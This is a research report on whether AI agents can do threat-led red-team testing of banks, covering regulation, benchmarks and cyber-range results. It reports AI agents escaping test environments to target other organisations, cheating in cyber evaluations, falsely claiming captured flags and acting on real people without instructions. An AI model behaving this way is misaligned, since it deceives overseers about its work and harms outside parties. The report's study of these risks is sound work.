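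The ECB's suggested questions for testing companies also support the case for human testers. Banks can ask for the name and exact role of each person who will manage or conduct the test. They can also ask how the company carries out tailored manual tests instead of relying on a standard set of tools. If an agent did everything, the company would have no good answer to either question. However, these are suggestions for interviews, not legal requirements.

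The ECB's guidance allows a red team to bring in outside helpers, such as a system specialist or a programmer. The helpers need only pass a background check, but the team must first consult the test manager and the control team lead. AI agents fit this category poorly despite its light requirements, because a background check makes no sense for software.

The authority has the final say and can block a contract. It can also withhold recognition after the attack has begun if the testers fail in their role or compromise the quality, safety or secrecy of the test. A bank whose provider planned to use an agent would take a large risk by not raising this with the test manager before signing.

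A provider could meet every requirement and still tell the bank little about the agent, because the rules for human testers have no equivalent for models. If a tester leaves, the control team lead and the test manager must agree to the replacement. No similar rule applies if a developer updates the model halfway through a test, even though the new version might act quite differently.

The ECB also strongly recommends using a new testing company for every test to bring in different methods and a fresh view, but two companies that use the same model may bring much the same view. A company that provides a bank's security services cannot test the bank if this creates a conflict of interest. A third gap is that the rules do not settle whether a conflict exists if the bank's defenders and testers depend on the same AI developer.

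Crisanto and colleagues argue that financial institutions should assess the whole AI system, meaning the model together with the software, permissions and computing power around it. If authorities applied the same approach to testers, they would have to examine the agent's harness as well as the CVs of the people who operate it. None of the requirements above provides for that.

### What authorities have said about AI in testing

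The ECB's most direct statement on AI tools is in its letter of 7 July 2026 to the heads of large banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). In it, Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, accepts that banks may use AI-based tools if they first assess the benefits and risks thoroughly and keep the tools subject to safeguards, human oversight and robust risk management.

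This letter offers only indirect support to people who want humans in charge. Its conditions apply to tools that scan a bank's systems for weaknesses, and it does not mention threat-led tests. The ECB would be inconsistent if it demanded human oversight of an AI scanner but not of an AI attacker, so one can reasonably infer that it would demand at least as much oversight of the attacker.

Proponents of agents can also cite the letter, because Buch does not specify who or what should carry out the high-speed exercises she recommends. Banks had to submit action plans by 31 October 2026. The ECB has promised to analyse the plans together and share its conclusions with the banks, and it could clarify this point then.

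Firms in the UK FCA's 2026 review told the regulator that frontier AI works best with specialist tools, careful validation, human expertise and human approval for riskier actions, according to Linklaters. Without these, the models produced many findings that were technically possible but hard to check or act on. Linklaters adds that boards should be able to show who is responsible for cyber activity that uses frontier AI and what limits apply to it. The firms' experience is evidence that people make these tools more useful, but the firms were examining their own systems, not carrying out covert attacks against defenders.

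CREST has done the most specific work, adding an optional AI module to its accreditation for ordinary penetration testing in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the module lets companies show clients and regulators that they govern their use of AI responsibly. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten companies to receive it, from Europe, India and the US. The module assesses the company that uses AI and does not certify that a particular agent is safe or capable.

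CREST has also published nine principles for the responsible use of AI. In September 2026, its *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* listed assurance for the "Use of AI in Threat-Led Penetration Testing" as coming soon. Since CBEST already depends on CREST's accreditation, this assurance may well become the UK's first formal standard on the subject.

As of 5 December 2026, neither the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nor any national TIBER team appears to have issued rules on AI agents in authority-led tests. Buch's letter refers banks to three of the centre's posts on frontier AI, which, judging by their titles, cover preparing defenders, patching software and keeping a defensive advantage.

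These scattered statements fit a wider pattern. Crisanto and colleagues, writing for the part of the BIS that supports financial supervisors, compared how authorities had responded to frontier AI and found them strengthening existing rules on cyber risk and resilience instead of writing separate regimes for AI. Regulators still want banks to install security updates, control access and prepare to recover from attacks, but faster and with closer attention from boards. They argue that AI has changed the speed and intensity of this work more than its foundations.

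If authorities treat testing in the same way, DORA's requirements for testers will stay in force and companies that use agents will have to meet them. Every test still needs the authority's approval at several points, so companies cannot treat silence on AI as permission. Crisanto and colleagues also see a need for targeted additions where institutions use autonomous AI. They name inventories and logs of what agents do, limits on the tools and data agents can reach, human approval for high-impact actions, and reliable ways to stop an agent. These measures are close to what supporters of human-led testing want, although the paper proposes them for AI in financial institutions generally and not for red teams.

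### The public record of agents in authority-led tests

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a TIBER-EU, DORA or CBEST test in which an AI agent replaced or joined the red team. This is only weak evidence that no such test has taken place, because the schemes use code names and EU rules forbid testers from disclosing results without authorisation.

Official paperwork might not show that an agent was used either. The attestation issued at the end of a DORA test must state whether the bank used internal testers, but it has no entry for AI. The red team's report doesn't have to state which steps a person carried out. A national authority that wanted to count tests involving agents would probably have to ask the testing companies.

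Little information is available about how red teams use new technology of any kind. The UK government's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, a study of how commercial red teams were adapting to emerging technologies, included interviews with 18 of the 294 organisations approached.

The public record of agents attacking real systems with permission comes from other kinds of testing. CERT-EU cites XBOW's results on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems. XBOW's agent topped the platform's US ranking in the first half of 2025 with nearly 1,060 reports, of which the organisations had confirmed and fixed 130. These figures show that companies already let an agent look for flaws in their systems, but they are little evidence of how one would perform in a covert attack lasting weeks, where it would have to reach a flag without the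 blue team noticing.

### The objection that human oversight is too slow

Those who favour agents reply that a human supervisor keeps the test from measuring what it should, namely how well an institution withstands constant AI attacks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) quotes the security engineer Max Moroz, who compares traditional testing to checking the locks once a year while AI-powered burglars constantly probe the house. On this view, requiring a person to approve the agent's work would bring back some of the slowness of traditional testing.

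If an agent needs approval for three risky actions on the same attack route, and the tester takes ten minutes over each, the pauses alone last 30 minutes. Criminals in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to spread from their first machine to others. If the agent requests approval at two in the morning, it may wait for hours. Defenders who stopped an agent slowed in this way would not know whether they could stop a faster attacker.

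Supporters of human control argue that a person can set limits in advance, in the red team test plan, instead of approving every action. Within those limits, an agent could work at full speed while a tester watched and could stop it.

The other answer is that real attackers pause too, since people directed both the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach.

However, the first answer weakens the case for human control. The more a tester approves in advance, the faster the agent can work and the less the tester knows about each step, until the tester is again answering for decisions that someone else's software made. Existing oversight would not help much, because it runs at a human pace. An agent that spread through a network in half an hour could reach its flag or cause an outage days before the next weekly report. A human supervising such an agent has to rely mostly on technical limits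 that work without anyone watching.

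## The case for keeping AI attackers off live systems

If a human cannot closely supervise an agent that crosses a network in half an hour, a bank could keep the agent off its live systems. On this view, banks should run AI attackers only in simulations or on copies of their systems, where mistakes harm nobody. The view also holds that banks would gain more from repairing known faults and practising recovery than from facing a cleverer attacker.

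No authority appears to have called for a ban on AI agents in live tests. The case for keeping them off live systems combines the views of different groups. UK regulators stress basic security, several authorities are adding AI to exercises that test recovery, and some researchers want agents to attack replicas of a bank's systems.

### The same weaknesses year after year

The Bank of England's thematic review of the 2025 CBEST tests, published in January 2026, covers 13 assessments and names no firms. Testers succeeded with 469 attack steps, an average of 36 per assessment.

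Many of the weaknesses testers exploited were simple. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some systems lacked security updates, and some helpdesks did little to check who was asking for help. Once inside, testers could move around because firms had given accounts too much access and put too few barriers between critical systems. Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks.

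The regulators reported much the same problems in the Bank of England's 2023 and 2024 reviews but did not say how many tests the reviews covered.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access | Critical systems that asked for only one proof of identity; weakly protected administrator accounts | Weak passwords, plain-text storage, shared administrator accounts | Weak passwords, plain-text storage, accounts with too much access |
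| Settings and updates | Insecure settings in key templates and certificates | Missing updates, inconsistent settings | Missing updates, inconsistent settings |
| Network barriers | Too little separation inside corporate networks | Too little separation, including between development and live systems | Too little separation, including between development and live systems |
| Detection and response | Missing or short-lived logs; too few specialists for complex incidents | Poorly tuned monitoring; failure to contain testers after detecting them | Poorly tuned monitoring; ineffective inspection of network traffic |
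| Staff | Passwords in easily accessible internal stores; technical details in job adverts | Susceptibility to deceptive emails; passwords in shared folders | Susceptibility to deceptive emails; helpdesks with weak identity checks |

Every year, tests at some of the country's most important financial firms find faults that security staff have known how to fix for decades. The similarity from year to year does not prove that banks ignore their test results. Each review covers only the firms in the latest cycle, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular bank repaired what an earlier test found. The regulators also don't publish how many firms had each weakness.

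The regulators blame recurring problems on quick repairs that leave the cause in place. "Tactical fixes alone are insufficient", they write in the 2025 review, and they name poor records of what a firm owns, weak identity controls and inadequate oversight of suppliers as underlying causes. A bank that deletes an exposed password file but gives staff no better place to keep passwords will probably have another by the next test. The regulators advise firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk before treating it as finished.

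### What an AI attacker would have added

In most of these tests, an AI attacker would probably have confirmed what the human testers found. Someone who finds an administrator's password in a spreadsheet doesn't need a cleverer method, and the bank has to make the same repair whoever finds the password.

In the 2024 tests, some blue teams detected the red team but failed to contain it. Those firms would have learned little from the speed of an AI agent, because a bank that cannot shut out human testers after spotting them could not shut out a faster attacker either.

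However, the reviews can only cover what the testers tried. A red team needs only one route to a flag, so it has little reason to spend weeks on a difficult one while an easy one is open. Easy faults would therefore dominate the findings even if the same firms had many subtle ones. An agent with time to try both easy and difficult routes could show a bank how exposed it would still be after fixing the basics.

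The argument is also much weaker for well-defended firms. The regulators noted in the 2023 review that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. A bank that has already stopped a good human team learns less from hiring another one, and it might need a stronger attacker to find its remaining weaknesses.

### More findings than firms can repair

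AI already finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* notes that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. It also notes that by 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

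Each flaw creates work for every bank that uses the software. Staff have to rule out a false alarm, judge how serious the flaw is, find the affected systems, test the repair and install it without breaking anything. The Bank expects faster patching to cause more errors and outages even if defenders keep up with attackers. In its worst-case scenario, the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws rises sharply and attackers exploit the same flaws at several firms at once.

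Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*, reports a similar concern at the UK's conduct regulator. Crisanto and colleagues add that in many incidents attackers now get in mainly through unpatched software. The argument is that if firms can't fix flaws as fast as they are found, an AI attacker would only add to the backlog.

This objection applies better to AI scanners than to AI attackers. A threat-led test traces a route an attacker could take through the bank instead of listing separate flaws, so it helps the bank decide what to repair first. That information is arguably more useful the longer the bank's repair backlog is.

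The advice to concentrate on basics may also be going out of date. In July, the Bank reported the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that established basics, such as quick patching and careful control of access, were the most effective near-term defence against AI-enabled attacks. At the time, the AI Security Institute had tested models only on simulated networks without active defenders, and the Bank warned firms not to assume that the models' limits would last. By December, the NCSC was describing a large jump in ability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Basic repairs remain worthwhile against stronger attackers, but they are less certain to be enough.

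### Attacking a copy

A replica lets an agent carry out attacks that no bank would allow on its live systems. Testers who reach a live payment system have to stop once they have shown that they could shut it down. In a replica, an agent could shut the system down, and the bank could see what else failed and time the restart.

*CyberAId* proposes such a replica, a digital twin, as an optional addition to its EU-funded design, in which AI agents would mainly interpret alerts from a bank's existing security software. The platform would turn each successful attack inside the twin into a rule for detecting the next one, and the bank would also use the results to rank its repairs.

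The researchers propose the twin but do not report building one, and they give no results from AI attackers inside it. They plan to test the platform in four settings, from private banking to high-frequency trading, but none of the plans includes an AI attack on a twin. The closest is a money-laundering case in which the platform could replay suspicious payments inside a twin so that analysts can study them safely. The researchers call the gap between laboratory evaluation and real use the largest barrier to adopting such systems.

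Testing on a replica can also be risky. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models have already left their test environments and targeted other organisations' systems. A bank would have to seal the replica off completely, because a forgotten connection to the real network could become a way into the bank. The CBEST findings give some reason to doubt that every bank could do this. In both 2024 and 2025, testers found firms without proper barriers between their development and live systems.

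The most accurate copy of a bank's systems would contain real customer records and working passwords, so a leak from it would be nearly as damaging as a leak from the bank. Using invented data and new passwords would make the copy safer but would also remove some of the faults that attackers exploit.

### Practising recovery

Some attackers will eventually get into a bank's systems, however well it repairs them. Supporters of this position therefore want to know how quickly the bank could restore its services, and regulators are paying more attention to this too.

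The Bank of England warns in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that advances in AI agents and open-weight models have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. According to Business Quarter, the report also confirms the frontier AI scenario for the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), which will examine how individual firms and the whole sector would respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

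Judging by earlier tests, the 2027 scenario will probably not involve an actual attack by AI. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains that in 2022 the Bank asked firms to model an incident that corrupted the data in a retail payments scheme. In 2024 it used scenarios of disruption to wholesale services, and participants supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond. One lesson from 2022, which a red team would not have taught firms, was that they should plan to limit the harm to customers, for example by giving them credit, as well as look for another way to deliver the payment.

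These tests are also limited, because firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, and the results take time. The Bank launched its 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud provider, in April 2026 and will publish the findings in summer 2027. If the 2027 test follows the same timetable, its findings on frontier AI will not appear until 2028, when the models in the scenario may be well out of date.

The Bank is also considering whether firms' current ability to recover is good enough. In July it said it might expect more for certain critical systems, such as the ability to rebuild them from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that would keep a minimum service running.

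Hong Kong's planned Cyber Resilience Testing Framework would come closer to a real emergency, because the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) wants it to cover "actual 'breach' situations". A working group under the Hong Kong Association of Banks is helping to develop it. Murdoch and Ngui (2026), in *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*, report that the HKMA presented the framework as a response to AI-driven threats such as Mythos.

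The framework will add to Hong Kong's existing simulated attacks, not replace them. Banks with a medium or high inherent risk must still undergo these attacks under the iCAST scheme, according to the law firm Timothy Loh LLP. The HKMA says its existing measures focus on prevention and detection, and it wants the new tests to cover what happens afterwards.

In the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, about a quarter of the banks had to restore systems in practice, while the rest just answered a questionnaire. A bank can honestly overestimate its backups in its answers and discover the mistake only when it tries to use them. The test started after the imaginary attack, so it made no difference whether the attacker was a human or an AI.

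An AI attacker might still change how much time defenders have during a recovery and how many firms need help at once. Many banks rely on the same cloud companies and software suppliers. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, has asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin reports. G7 finance ministers have approved discussion exercises on frontier AI attacks, according to Sellers (2026) in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. The Bank of England scheduled another exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

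The strongest argument for exercises is that a threat-led test attacks only one institution. Even a perfect AI attacker in such a test would not show whether the financial system could cope with ten banks failing in the same week.

### What copies and exercises leave out

Supporters of live testing reply that real attacks succeed through details that nobody would think to put in a copy of the system. This is why TIBER-EU and CBEST both use live systems. The Bank of England says in the 2024 review that it uses them to make the testing "as accurate as possible".

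Old systems are the clearest example. A bank builds a copy from its records of what it owns, but the NCSC warns in the same review that growing organisations tend to overlook old and unmanaged equipment. A forgotten server would be missing from the records and therefore from the copy, but a real attacker could still find it.

Permissions cause a similar problem. An employee who moved from payments to human resources six years ago might still have both sets of access rights. A replica built from the bank's design documents would give this person only the rights they should have. An exact copy of the live accounts would preserve the mistake, but a bank cannot copy its suppliers' systems, because they belong to someone else. Supplier compromise was among the most common scenarios in the 2025 CBEST tests.

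A copy also has no staff to answer a helpdesk call at the end of a long shift or open a deceptive email between meetings. *CyberAId* cites industry surveys in which about two-thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts, and most breaches followed alerts that nobody had investigated. If a bank asked its blue team to defend a replica, the alerts the agent triggered would arrive without the usual thousands of others, and the defenders would know that an attack was coming.

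Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their decisions without necessarily facing an attack on real servers, leave out even more. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts the US preference for these exercises with CBEST. In 2024, testers found that some UK firms lacked separate communication channels for incidents, so an attacker inside the network could watch the firm plan its response. A firm unaware of this gap would be unlikely to raise it in a tabletop exercise.

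These are good reasons to test live systems, but they do not show that the attacker has to be an AI. Human red teams already encounter forgotten servers, excessive permissions and tired staff. Someone who wants to keep agents off live systems can accept all these reasons and still propose that people attack the real bank while agents attack the copy. The Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities, alongside its plans for the stress test, but the public plans do not specify whether humans or agents would play those attackers.

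Under such a division of work, defenders would still never face an unexpected machine-speed attack on an ordinary day. A test on a replica can show whether the bank's automatic defences are fast enough, but not whether the person on duty would believe the alarm in time.

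## Can AI agents do the work of a human red team?

An agent can replace human testers only if it can do their work, whether it attacks a replica or the real bank. A red team has to find a way in, move through the network and reach the flag while staying hidden from the defenders. It may also have to deceive staff, and it must judge what its access would mean for the business and report what it did.

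Researchers have mostly studied the technical parts of this work, which are the easiest to score. The verdicts in the table are based on a study of a live university network, the UK government's tests on simulated networks, one company's tests of individual hacking skills, and a comparison of open-source hacking agents.

| Part of the work | Verdict | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Shown | No success against the best-protected targets |
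| Moving through the network | Shown in simulations | Nobody was defending the networks |
| Reaching the flag | Shown in simulations | Some agents report flags they have not reached |
| Deceiving people | Untested in these studies | The rules barred it, or there were no people to deceive |
| Judging business impact | Untested in these studies | Researchers chose the targets and rated the findings |
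| Reporting | Partly shown | Agents submit far more false findings than humans |
| Staying undetected | Partly shown | Tests covered separate tasks, not a whole attack |

### Finding a way in

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack the same live network, which belonged to a large research university's computer science department and contained about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work within four days. The agents worked from the same kind of machine as the humans.

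The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. In it, a supervising model divides the work among helper agents, up to eight at once in this study, and a separate module checks each finding before submission. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten to keep the comparison with the humans fair.

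Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with eight severity points for a critical flaw and one for a minor observation. Testers received fewer points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four humans | 7 to 13 each | All | 65.0 to 90.0 |
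| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three humans | 4 to 6 each | All but one | 39.0 to 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two humans | 4 and 3 | 3 each | 26.4 and 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, stalled early on.

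The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but agents' results overall were much more mixed. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS beat five, and Codex, running on the same model in a different harness, beat two. The researchers acknowledge that the groups were too small for statistical tests. The scoring also rewarded technically difficult findings, whereas ordinary penetration testers usually start with the easiest ones.

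Agents and humans missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS, which handled the page's graphical interface badly, reported only minor faults in that system and moved on. But it broke into an old server that every human had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and with some level of hint it found each one at least once. They conclude that it had trouble recognising where to look, not carrying out the attack. A red team's threat intelligence report might supply some of those hints, although it describes likely attackers and exposed information, not specific flaws.

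The study's cost comparison often favours agents, but it depends on the version. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a US penetration tester, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. It still looks cheaper per result. The researchers paid each professional $2,000, or about $290 per valid finding, while the second-placed agent used about $66 of computing per valid finding. Neither agent's price includes the wages of the people who supervised it. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network.

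The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are much stronger. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had OpenAI's model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy tasks, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the elite tasks, whose targets were fully hardened.

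A weaker model can fail even when the flaw is public knowledge. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source hacking agents and two general-purpose coding agents on the same practice targets, mostly using DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 attempt logs. On one target with a well-documented flaw, the agents identified it in 25 of 30 attempts but captured the flag in only 8. The two coding agents, given only brief instructions, outscored most of the specialised systems, so the label "hacking agent" is a poor guide to a product's ability.

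The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that its staff had used leading models over two weeks to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of its research platform. The staff found and fixed several real problems, but they knew the system and directed the search, so the exercise was closer to an internal audit than to a break-in.

The results show that agents can find and exploit technical flaws on live networks. Nobody has published a comparable trial on a major bank, whose outward-facing systems are probably harder to break into than a university's.

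### Moving through the network

Once inside, a red team has to get from the first machine to the systems that matter. ARTEMIS was weak at this on the university network. It usually reported a flaw as soon as it found one and moved on, while the best humans used the flaw to get further into the network. The stronger evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice or measurement.

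AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. An early version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts on a network with no active defences. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

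These two ranges contain weaknesses that their designers arranged into a route, so a model could succeed by finding that route. AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", without a planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

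AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first tests, in which the models had to gain administrative control of the research zone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

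*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI gave the models only an objective. The models worked out how the protected services behaved, tested their ideas and built or repaired tools as they went, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run bank:

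- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them.
- Software on the machines could block some malicious activity automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
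- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines.

The setup mistake amounted to an unplanned leg-up, so Zero Energy is much better evidence of moving around inside a network than of breaking in from outside.

Other conditions probably made the range harder than many real institutions. It had none of the forgotten servers, exposed passwords and leftover access rights that help attackers. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that pass through them. AISI adds that a better harness, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what a red team using AI as a tool would most want to know.

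Human teams also do better on some networks than on others. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that two red-team exercises by CISA, the US government's cyber-security agency, ended very differently because of the obstacles the testers met. Twelve successes out of twelve on a network without a planted route still show that an agent can cross a hardened network unaided, but not whether it could do so with defenders trying to stop it.

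### Reaching the flag

To capture a flag, an agent has to link many steps without losing track of what it has learned. The systems that Peng and colleagues compared often failed at this. One target could be compromised only by combining several weaknesses. In 30 attempts, the agents missed at least one weakness 10 times, found them all but did not combine them 11 times, went wrong while combining them 4 times, and captured the flag 5 times. The researchers attributed one of those successes to coincidence.

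A better model made a large difference. Three simple systems that had failed on this target with DeepSeek V3.2 all captured the flag when they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 instead. The results on AISI's ranges point the same way, and AISI has had to raise its estimates of how fast models are improving at such tasks.

Some agents also report flags they have not captured. Peng and colleagues say in their introduction that 8 of the 13 open-source systems did so, though their detailed count names only six, with 28 cases between them. Usually the agent mistook similar-looking text for the flag, in one case text it had itself entered as a test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 made the same kind of mistake. An agent that does this stops before completing the attack.

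A control team would catch most false claims to have captured a flag, because it chose the flag and can check whether anyone has read the marked file or prepared the one-euro transfer. It would find it harder to notice that an agent had reached a real flag by a route the rules did not allow, and the bank could then credit the agent with an attack it had not carried out. Such cheating could well happen, since AISI wrote in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber abilities.

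### Deceiving people

Agents' ability to deceive a bank's staff is almost untested. The university's rules barred both humans and agents from using deceptive emails and similar tricks, and Zero Energy had no real users. CBEST testers regularly succeed in deceiving staff, so an agent that can use only technical flaws would miss some of the easiest ways into a bank.

In related research, AISI has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, but persuading a volunteer in an experiment is different from persuading a wary employee to reset a password. AISI also has a method for measuring how far AI models can help with fraud, but it doesn't measure whether they can run the fraud themselves.

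AISI also introduced a benchmark called RealityTest in June 2026, which measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. Developers want this honesty in a chatbot, but it would hinder an attack agent that had to impersonate a person on a helpdesk call.

In 122 test runs across seven models, AISI found that some agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations, a worrying sign that agents will act on outsiders without instructions. In one case, according to DataCentreNews UK, a software maintainer rejected code that an agent had submitted. That incident is evidence about whether agents can be controlled more than about how skilled they are.

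### Judging business impact

The control team makes many of the judgements about a bank's business before the attack, when it sets the flags, so it could in principle tell an agent exactly what to aim for. The testers still have to decide which of two routes matters more and when an action is too dangerous. In the replay, they also have to explain what they could have done with more time.

None of these studies asked an agent to make such decisions. AISI told the models which zone to capture. Lin and colleagues rated the severity of each finding themselves, on a general scale based on the flaw, not on what the machine is for. On such a scale, a critical flaw would get the same rating on a server that holds the canteen menu as on one that holds payments awaiting release. A bank would want a tester to recognise, without being told, that the flaw matters more on the second server.

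The study gives a small hint about how well ARTEMIS sets priorities. It found plenty of serious flaws, and only one human earned more points for severity than its better version. But it also reported minor faults in one system and moved on without noticing that the same system offered control of several machines. An experienced tester would normally ask what else such a system could be used for. Newer models may do better, and the Zero Energy runs suggest that they pursue a goal for much longer. But somebody else chose the goals in those runs, so they are not evidence that the models could have chosen them.

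### Reporting

The professionals on the university network submitted 71 findings, of which 2 were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 7 were invalid, even though a module in the harness had checked each one first. In one false finding, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a standard password. The site had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

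A false finding in an ordinary penetration test wastes a few hours. It can do more harm in a threat-led test, because the blue team's report, the remediation plan and the attestation all depend on the red team's account. One invented step could send the blue team looking for log entries that don't exist, or lead the bank to repair something that wasn't broken.

An agent's harness can record every command and reply, which is one advantage over human testers, who have to keep a log while they work and may forget to write something down. But someone or something still has to turn that record into a report. Peng and colleagues found that a single session could produce tens or even hundreds of thousands of lines of logs. Models could summarise short stretches well, but they struggled to pick out the decisive moments and the causes of failure from a whole session. A red team test report has to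 contain roughly this information, including the routes that failed.

AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. The need for such a tool suggests that these records are hard to read, even for specialists. For now, agents can supply material for a report, but a person would have to check the findings and explain why each attack worked.

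### Staying undetected

Stealth matters more in a threat-led test than in an ordinary penetration test, because a threat-led test is meant to show how the bank's defenders react. An ordinary penetration tester can set off every alarm and still produce a useful list of flaws. But if an AI agent in a threat-led test triggers a dozen alerts in its first hour and the blue team shuts it out, the bank may conclude that its monitoring works, even though a patient criminal on the same route might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

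What the blue team can learn also depends on the red team's stealth. If the red team reaches the payment system without triggering an alert, the bank can see in the replay exactly where its monitoring failed. A red team that is easily detected leaves those gaps undiscovered, however many flags it could have captured on an undefended network.

The live study by Lin and colleagues does not measure stealth, because detection is not part of the score. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that their defences would otherwise have blocked. In a real test, blocking one of those actions might have ended the attack.

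AISI's ranges have a similar gap. In July 2026, AISI acknowledged that the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. An agent therefore has no reason to choose a slow route that avoids detection over a fast one that triggers alerts. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already criticised simple hacking challenges for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. Zero Energy partly filled this gap with automatic protection software. The models succeeded despite it, but a person reading its alerts might have noticed the attacks.

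Irregular tested evasion directly, as one of three skills in a set of 22 short, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. That total covers all three skills, so it is only indirect evidence about evasion, and a model that solves a task once in several attempts may fail when it has a single chance. Evading detection in a short task is also very different from working undetected inside a bank for weeks.

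Supporters of agents could argue that a fast enough attacker does not need to hide, but the Zero Energy results do not support this yet. An agent that reached the payment system before anyone on duty had read the first alert would still test whether the bank could respond in time. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a security team that noticed it in the first hour would have had more than fourteen hours to stop it. The same attack took GPT-6 Astra almost three times as long, so the time to respond may shrink quickly with newer models.

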